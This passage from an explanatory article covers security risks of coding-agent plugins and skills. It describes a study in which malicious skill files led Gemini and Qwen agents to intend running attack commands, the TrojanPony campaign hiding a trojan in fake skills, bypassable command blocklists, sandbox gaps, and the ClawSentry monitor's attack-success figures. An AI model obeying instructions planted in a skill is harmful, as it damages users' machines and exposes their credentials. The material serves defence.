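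The Gemini result is the more reliable of the two. Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote, and their individual estimates for Gemini ranged from 88% to 97%. For Qwen they ranged from 22% to 95%, and the judges agreed no more often than chance. Qwen often mentioned the preflight step and then went on with the web app, which makes its intention hard to classify. One researcher labelled 240 transcripts, mostly ones the judges had disagreed on, without seeing their votes. The team used these labels to estimate a rate of 70.9% for Qwen. This estimate supports the majority vote, but it depends on one person's reading.

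The researchers call their rates a lower bound because they used only one simple trick, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The request told the agent to review the available skills and to "execute necessary steps non-interactively", and nobody was there to approve or refuse a command. The study didn't test Claude Code or Codex. A blog post about Codex, *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, says the researchers "proved the skill-file interface is catastrophically exploitable", but a count of stated intentions can't prove that.

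The agents explicitly recognised the attack in 112 runs, or about 2%. In one, Qwen noticed a command that would delete the whole file system and decided to build the app without it. In another 74 runs, Qwen skipped the step because it seemed irrelevant to a web app. In most of the other runs where the attack failed, the agent overlooked the instruction or didn't commit to it. At least with these two models, a marketplace therefore shouldn't count on the agent to catch what its reviewers miss.

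The study didn't test whether a review would have caught the skills. Many would probably have been easy to find because their files contained the attack command in plain text, but a careful attacker would hide it better.

### TrojanPony

The TrojanPony campaign, which AIR described in November 2026, hid its malicious code outside the skill's text. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), a summary of AIR's report, the attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins since July, including working versions of ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills.

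Each copy also contained a renamed copy of the genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. When a Windows program starts, it loads shared code from files called DLLs, which it may take from its own folder. The attacker put a malicious DLL next to the updater and gave it the name of one the updater loads, so the signed program loaded the attacker's code.

That code told Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore several folders, and then installed a trojan called MopsStealer. The trojan survives a restart and can download further modules that steal credentials. The copy of ponytail ran the updater during installation, while agents-council ran it every time the user used the skill. A plugin version ran it hidden and with administrator rights.

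Most of the 487 repositories AIR counted were ordinary GitHub projects, which anyone can publish without a marketplace's review. The attacker's original account no longer exists, but forks of its repositories survived. Five malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, according to IT之家, and the researchers suspect somebody inflated the number. The 20 compromised repositories all belonged to one developer, whose access token the attacker had stolen. One of them, a tutorial with 3,300 stars, was unrelated to agents.

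Marketplace review didn't stop the campaign entirely either. On 26 November, one of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh and had passed three independent security audits. IT之家 adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal, so a lookup there would have found no record of them. The updater would also have looked legitimate because it was a real Notepad++ program with a valid signature. If the audits concentrated on the skill's text, they would have found working instructions copied from a legitimate project.

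A simple file inventory could have done better. ThreatRoundup advises users to treat an .exe or .dll file in a skill as a warning sign, since a package of instructions for a coding agent seldom needs its own Windows program. The rule works less well for plugins, because some, such as release-helper, have good reasons to include executables.

### What the rates mean for whole plugins

These audits count single skills, so they don't give the share of plugins that are dangerous. A plugin with ten skills isn't simply ten times as risky as one skill. Suppose 5.2% of skills have a high-severity pattern, as in Liu and colleagues' sample. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one had such a pattern would be:

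1 − 0.948¹⁰ ≈ 41%

If one author wrote all ten and was either careful or careless throughout, the chance could be as low as 5.2%. The figure for a typical plugin is probably nearer the lower end, because most bundles have one main author, but the skill audits don't measure how similar the parts of a bundle are.

They also leave out many of the parts that distinguish a plugin from a skill. Liu and colleagues cite early research in which 7.2% of MCP servers had vulnerabilities and 5.5% had tool descriptions that could mislead a model. Those servers weren't necessarily in plugins, and a rate for servers can't be added to a rate for skills, since the same plugin may have problems in both. A rate for servers also doesn't measure how the parts of a plugin affect one another.

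To measure this, researchers would have to install each plugin with its dependencies, record everything that starts, and test the parts together. That is much slower than scanning 30,000 text files. But users would probably learn more about their own risk from a study of the few hundred most-installed plugins than from another scan of an entire registry, where many skills may have hardly any users.

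## Limits that can be placed on an installed plugin

Maya doesn't have to wait for better audits to reduce her own risk. She can run fewer of a plugin's components or give them less access to her machine, and her employer can restrict where plugins come from. Every control leaves something open:

| Control | Who applies it | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying one skill out of a plugin | User | Every other component | Whatever the skill tells the agent to do |
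| Shipping a plugin turned off | Author | Anything running before the user turns it on | Everything after that |
| Allowing only managed hooks | Administrator | Hooks the organisation hasn't approved | Skills and local servers |
| Sandbox for shell commands | User or administrator | Most writing outside the project by the agent's commands | Hooks, local servers and monitors |
| Sandbox or container around the whole client | User or administrator | Access to the rest of the machine | Files and credentials inside the boundary |
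| List of permitted marketplaces | Administrator | Fetching plugins from anywhere else | Bad plugins in a permitted marketplace |
| Uninstalling | User | Future sessions loading the plugin | Open sessions, changes elsewhere on the machine and stolen credentials |

### Running fewer components

If Maya only wants changelogs, her best option is to keep just the changelog skill. Anthropic notes that skills work without a plugin and that a skill in the user's personal skills folder is available in every project. Maya could copy `write-changelog` there and uninstall both plugins, leaving her with one component instead of nine. She would no longer get the author's fixes, and she should still read the skill's settings, since they can approve tools or register hooks. Copying the skill wouldn't work for `prepare-release`, which needs the build server.

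Users can also turn off the shell commands that a skill runs before the model reads it. The setting `disableSkillShellExecution` does this and leaves the rest of the skill available, according to a security guide by the developer muhammadusmangm. Skills that need those commands then fail visibly.

Authors can ship a Claude Code plugin turned off by default, but Anthropic says that changing the default in a later release doesn't affect users whose settings already list the plugin as on. An author who adds an expensive server in version 2 therefore can't use the default to make those users opt in.

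Administrators can set broader limits. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's summary, lists settings that allow only the hooks or MCP servers an organisation manages. It also lists `strictPluginOnlyCustomization`, which restricts skills, subagents, hooks and servers to those from plugins or managed settings. That setting would presumably block the skill Maya had copied out of release-helper and push her back towards the full bundle.

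These switches can also disable customisations unrelated to the plugin being deployed. For this reason, Atlan, a data-catalogue company, leaves the managed-hooks setting and `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` out of its template for deploying its plugin.

### Giving each component less power

Claude Code ignores any hooks, MCP servers or permission mode that a plugin's subagent declares for itself. The plugin's author can restrict the subagent further by listing tools it may not use, such as Write and Edit in Anthropic's example. That limit is sensible for a code reviewer, but a subagent that can run shell commands can still use them to change files.

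Channels, which let a plugin's server push messages into a session, have their own allowlist. By default, it contains plugins chosen by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's settings reference, an administrator can replace it with another list, or with an empty one to block every channel. Blocking channels removes one way for outside text to reach the agent, but the agent can still read whatever a server returns from a tool call.

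A list of forbidden commands is a much weaker limit, because a rule against one spelling of a command doesn't necessarily stop another command with the same effect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of them were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

### Declared capabilities in Hermes Agent

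Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, has a permission system closer to Chrome's. According to the company's *Build a Hermes Plugin*, a plugin's manifest lists the privileged functions it requests, such as replacing a built-in tool or choosing the model that answers the plugin's requests. The user sees this list when installing or enabling the plugin and consents once. If an update adds a capability, Hermes asks the user to approve only the addition.

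Hermes enables a capability only if the plugin's author declared it and the user accepted it. The plugin can check which capabilities it has and adjust. In the guide's example, a plugin that isn't allowed to replace a built-in tool offers its own version under another name.

But the list covers only functions that Hermes provides. A native Hermes plugin is Python code that runs inside the agent's process with the user's permissions. It could declare no capabilities and still read Maya's SSH keys, and the consent screen wouldn't mention that access. Nous Research says that capabilities are "consent + audit, not a sandbox". A hostile plugin might be able to rewrite the code that checks its capabilities. Plugins that alter the agent's core functions aren't allowed in the Hermes catalogue, but users can install plugins from elsewhere.

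The similar-looking `provides_tools` field in the manifest doesn't restrict plugins that users install. The catalogue rejects a plugin whose list of tools is wrong, but once the user enables a plugin, Hermes makes available every tool its code registers, whether or not the author listed it.

Hermes limits access more effectively when it holds the credential itself. If a plugin needs the user's ChatGPT subscription, Hermes can make the request and return only the response, so the plugin never receives the access token. The guide also tells authors not to read the file that contains the token, but a malicious author could ignore this rule.

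Hermes installs packages in the shared Agent Plugins format turned off unless the user explicitly enables them. A package's author can mark a server as untrusted, and Hermes then asks the user before calling any tool without a read-only label, or refuses the call if the run is unattended. The author can also declare what each call costs and set a limit per chat. If an image costs 20 credits and the limit is 100, the sixth image needs approval. These are useful protections against an agent's mistakes, but they offer little protection against a dishonest publisher because the server supplies the read-only labels and the author supplies the prices.

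### What each sandbox covers

A sandbox doesn't depend on an honest declaration, but it limits only what runs inside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves out most of the components that start without the model:

| Component | Claude Code's shell sandbox | Sandbox runtime, container or virtual machine around Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Commands the agent runs, including files in `bin/` | Inside | Inside |
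| Hooks that run commands | Outside | Inside |
| Local MCP servers | Outside | Inside |
| Plugin monitors | Outside | Inside |
| Language servers | Outside | Inside |
| Remote MCP servers | On another machine | On another machine |

The shell sandbox is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Anthropic says that when it is on, commands can write to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Commands need approval to contact a new internet domain. They can also read the rest of the home directory unless an extra setting blocks it.

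Two other defaults weaken the sandbox, though users can turn both off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, subject to the usual permission rules. The sandbox also reduces prompts by default, because Claude Code approves most sandboxed commands automatically. Maya might therefore never be asked about `bump-version`, but the program could do much less damage.

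To contain hooks and local servers, Maya would have to run Claude Code itself in an isolated environment. Anthropic offers a sandbox runtime that does this without Docker, the usual container software, and rates the set-up effort as low. A development container takes a little more work. According to Anthropic's announcement, the runtime can also confine a single MCP server, so she could restrict just the build server. The announcement recommends limiting both file and network access, since a compromised agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

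Anthropic says the shell sandbox isn't sufficient on its own for unattended runs. It also describes auto mode's classifier as a check on individual actions, not an isolation boundary.

A container protects only the files outside it. If Maya gives the container her whole home directory because a hook needs one Git setting, the hook can still read her keys. Isolation can also slow the agent down. Rashidi describes IsolateGPT, a research system that separates third-party components and adds less than 30% overhead on most queries its developers tested. The survey found that researchers almost never compare isolation and permission systems on the same benchmark, so there is little evidence on which gives better protection for the inconvenience.

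### A monitor that checks actions

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source monitor for Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Kimi CLI. It reviews a skill package before the agent uses it. During a session, it holds each action until fixed rules allow or block it, and sends unclear cases to a language model that can read files but not change anything. It also keeps a record of what it has blocked, so if it stops an agent from deleting a credentials file, it can recognise a second attempt that uses a different command.

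In tests with Codex and GPT-5.4, the defense cut the success rate of skill attacks hidden in legitimate tasks from 39.55% to 2.61%. Success on the legitimate tasks barely changed, from 83.78% to 83.05%. On a second benchmark, with five combinations of agent and model, attack success rates fell from 33.5–49.7% to 9.09–15.03%, and the agents still completed 98.7% of tasks with clean skills.

The 2.61% was the best result. Daniel Vaughan's *ClawSentry*, a summary for Codex users, lists four other combinations on the first benchmark, with which 6.82–14.29% of attacks still succeeded. The Claude Code tests used GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-2.7 instead of Anthropic's models, so they don't show how well the monitor works with Claude.

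False alarms could be a problem in everyday use. In a test of 101 packages, the first-use review caught 43 to 48 of the 48 malicious ones and wrongly blocked 3 or 4 of the 53 clean ones. If 1% of packages were malicious, which is probably too high for a large registry today, then at the same error rates the review would correctly block 9 or 10 packages in every thousand and wrongly block 56 to 75. Users would be tempted to turn the blocks into warnings, but in an experiment this change raised the attack rate from 8.47% to 24.56%.

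The overhead looks manageable. Fixed rules settled 86.2% of the 8,310 events in 300 test runs, which left about four events per run for a model to review. Vaughan points out that the paper doesn't report how long these reviews take. A developer might accept a delay before a deployment but not before one in seven actions.

The monitor can block the agent's call to release-helper's build server, but it presumably can't detect what the server does by itself. The package review would have to catch that in advance. A company that installs the monitor also relies on the monitor's developers and on the AI provider that supplies the reviewing model.

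*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter-weight tool that only screens skill files. It averaged about 0.8 seconds per file and flagged 1.13% of clean skills, but it missed about 23% of malicious ones. The test assumed that attackers didn't know about the tool, an assumption that would become less realistic if many people used it.

### Restricting where plugins come from

An organisation can deploy managed settings, which override nearly all of a developer's own settings. One of these, `strictKnownMarketplaces`, limits which marketplaces Claude Code can use. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* explains that leaving it unset allows every marketplace, while an empty list allows none. Claude Code checks the list when someone adds a marketplace and when it installs or updates a plugin, so a developer can't keep fetching plugins from a forbidden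 marketplace they added before the policy.

Administrators can also restrict MCP servers, but despite its name, the `allowManagedMcpServersOnly` setting may not block unapproved servers on its own. According to Anthropic, if no administrator has supplied a list of approved servers, Claude Code normally loads every server that isn't specifically blocked.

The policy may also not apply in every session. By default, Claude Code uses one source of managed settings and ignores most keys in the others without a warning. Cowork sessions can't read a policy file on the user's computer if they run remotely or in a full virtual machine locally, so an organisation that chooses the virtual machine for its stronger isolation loses the restrictions in that file. Anthropic's website separately checks the marketplace lists when somebody adds a Git marketplace there or in Cowork.

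A company can avoid public catalogues by running its own. Anthropic lets organisations upload plugins or sync them from a private or internal GitHub repository. Uploading a plugin with an existing name replaces the old version automatically, so the company should limit who can upload. Anthropic also offers to scan uploads. A failed scan blocks the plugin, but users can continue after a "warn" result if they acknowledge a caution banner.

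Codex has an administrator file, `requirements.toml`, which PromptArmor presents as the counterpart to Claude Code's managed settings. Individual users already have Codex's separate review of hooks. According to Vaughan, Codex has no hook event for installing a plugin, so a company that wants its own check at installation needs a workaround.

GitHub's equivalent file for Copilot can specify which marketplaces users can browse and which plugins install automatically. According to Wombatech's copy of GitHub's documentation, Copilot applies the file when a user signs in. These settings make getting an approved plugin easier for developers than looking for one themselves. But if an administrator approves a bad plugin for automatic installation, it reaches everyone at once.

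Britain's environment department, Defra, has a stricter policy for now. Its *Claude Code plugin marketplace* says that plugins aren't yet approved for delivery work and tells teams to ask before installing one. The department acknowledges that plugins can speed teams up considerably, so teams lose some speed while they wait for approval.

### A review of release-helper

Suppose Maya's team decides to use release-helper for real releases, and she reviews it first. Her findings here are invented.

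1. **List the components.** Maya runs `claude plugin details` for both plugins. The command lists skills, subagents, hooks and servers, but not monitors or executables, so she also checks the folders, the manifests and the marketplace entries. She finds all nine components and no monitors.
2. **Read the hooks first.** These run without the model, so she wants to know exactly what they do. The session-start hook checks for unreleased changes, as promised, but also sends the project's name to the author's website.
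3. **Read the skills.** Red Hat recommends looking for paths unrelated to the task, web addresses that include the contents of files, and phrases such as "regardless of" or "even if not asked". An honest skill may contain some of these, so Maya asks whether making a release requires them. She also reads the examples, where a reviewer might easily overlook an instruction.
4. **Trace remote addresses and dependencies.** She confirms the deployment server's address on the company's own website. The build server accepts a range of library versions, so she adds a lockfile and changes the installation command to follow it.
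5. **Remove what the team doesn't need.** The team already has a formatter. Maya makes a copy of the repository, deletes the dependency on commit-style and takes out the code that contacts the author's website. Seven components remain.
6. **Pin the version.** She adds the edited copy to the team's marketplace with its full commit identifier, so that her colleagues get the files she reviewed.
7. **Limit the credentials.** The team creates a deployment account that can update a test website but not the public one. Maya runs Claude Code in a container without her SSH keys or other cloud credentials.
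8. **Repeat the review for updates.** Claude Code keeps the previous version on disk for about seven days, so she can compare the two folders. The guide by muhammadusmangm recommends rereading changes to the manifest and hook scripts. Maya also checks the skills and the lockfile, because either could change what happens on her machine.

This might take an afternoon, which is reasonable for a team that will use the plugin every week but excessive for one person who wants a changelog. Maya also has to bring the original author's fixes into the team's copy. If she stops, her colleagues could end up with a carefully reviewed but outdated plugin.

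### Removing a plugin

Maya should learn how to remove release-helper before she needs to do it in a hurry. Disabling it is quick, but a running monitor continues until its session ends. Uninstalling it doesn't stop everything immediately either, because Anthropic keeps the removed version's files for about seven days so that other open sessions can continue using it. If she suspects the plugin is malicious, she should end every Claude Code session on the machine.

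She should also remove the dependencies with `--prune`. Claude Code lists plugins that the user hasn't used recently, but Anthropic's description of the list mentions only plugins that users installed themselves, so an automatically installed dependency such as commit-style might not appear.

Who can remove a plugin depends on how it was installed. If a project's shared settings turn it on, Claude Code prompts the user to choose between disabling it for one user and uninstalling it for everyone. Users go to claude.ai to remove a plugin that came from their account there. Only an administrator can remove a plugin that the organisation installed through managed settings. Administrators can also block an MCP server for everyone. Most policy changes take effect in running sessions without a restart.

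Claude Code normally deletes a plugin's data folder when the plugin is uninstalled from the last scope that uses it. The `--keep-data` option preserves the folder, which is useful for reinstalling the plugin or investigating it, since the folder may contain evidence of what the plugin did. If Maya suspects an attack, she should also copy the plugin's own files before Claude Code deletes them.

Claude Code can't undo changes that a hook or server made elsewhere. After October's attack through Cursor's extension marketplace, for example, uninstalling the altered extension could leave its background scripts running. Maya would have to check for new start-up programs, scheduled tasks and SSH keys, or rebuild the machine if she couldn't be sure she had found every change.

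The last step is to deal with credentials. If she is removing release-helper only because she no longer wants it, she just has to revoke its access at the deployment company. If it was malicious, she should replace every key and password that its hooks or local server could have read, including any in environment variables and project files. She should do this from a clean machine, because a program that is still running could steal the replacements. Deleting an old key from her computer isn't enough, since the attacker may have a copy.

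### Approving components separately

Maya could have avoided much of this work if the installation screen had let her accept the changelog skill and decline the rest. Separate approval would also help users who want an option between giving an agent free access and supervising everything it does. Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that agents often gave users only those two choices for file access.

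If ten colleagues installed release-helper and each answered a question about every component, they would answer 90 questions instead of ten. Updates would add more questions and make prompt fatigue worse.

Broken workflows may be the larger problem. If users can accept or decline each of nine components, there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and no author will test them all. If Maya declined the build server, the agent might try to build with shell commands instead. This could be safer, since permission rules and the shell sandbox would apply, but it would probably be less reliable. If she declined the test check, she would lose its protection, just as she would if she left it unreviewed in Codex.

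A better compromise would be for the client to request two approvals, one for the components that the model or user chooses to use and one for everything that starts by itself. The plugin's author would mark which skills need the second group, so that the client could turn those skills off too if the user declined that group. An update would need new approval only if it added something to the second group. Hermes already shows that a client can ask about additions alone and that a plugin can adjust when the user refuses. Agent Plugins 1.0 has no field for marking these skills, so each client would have to add its own.

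Most users would probably accept both groups, because plugins such as Superpowers depend on their hooks, but they would at least know they were accepting a program.
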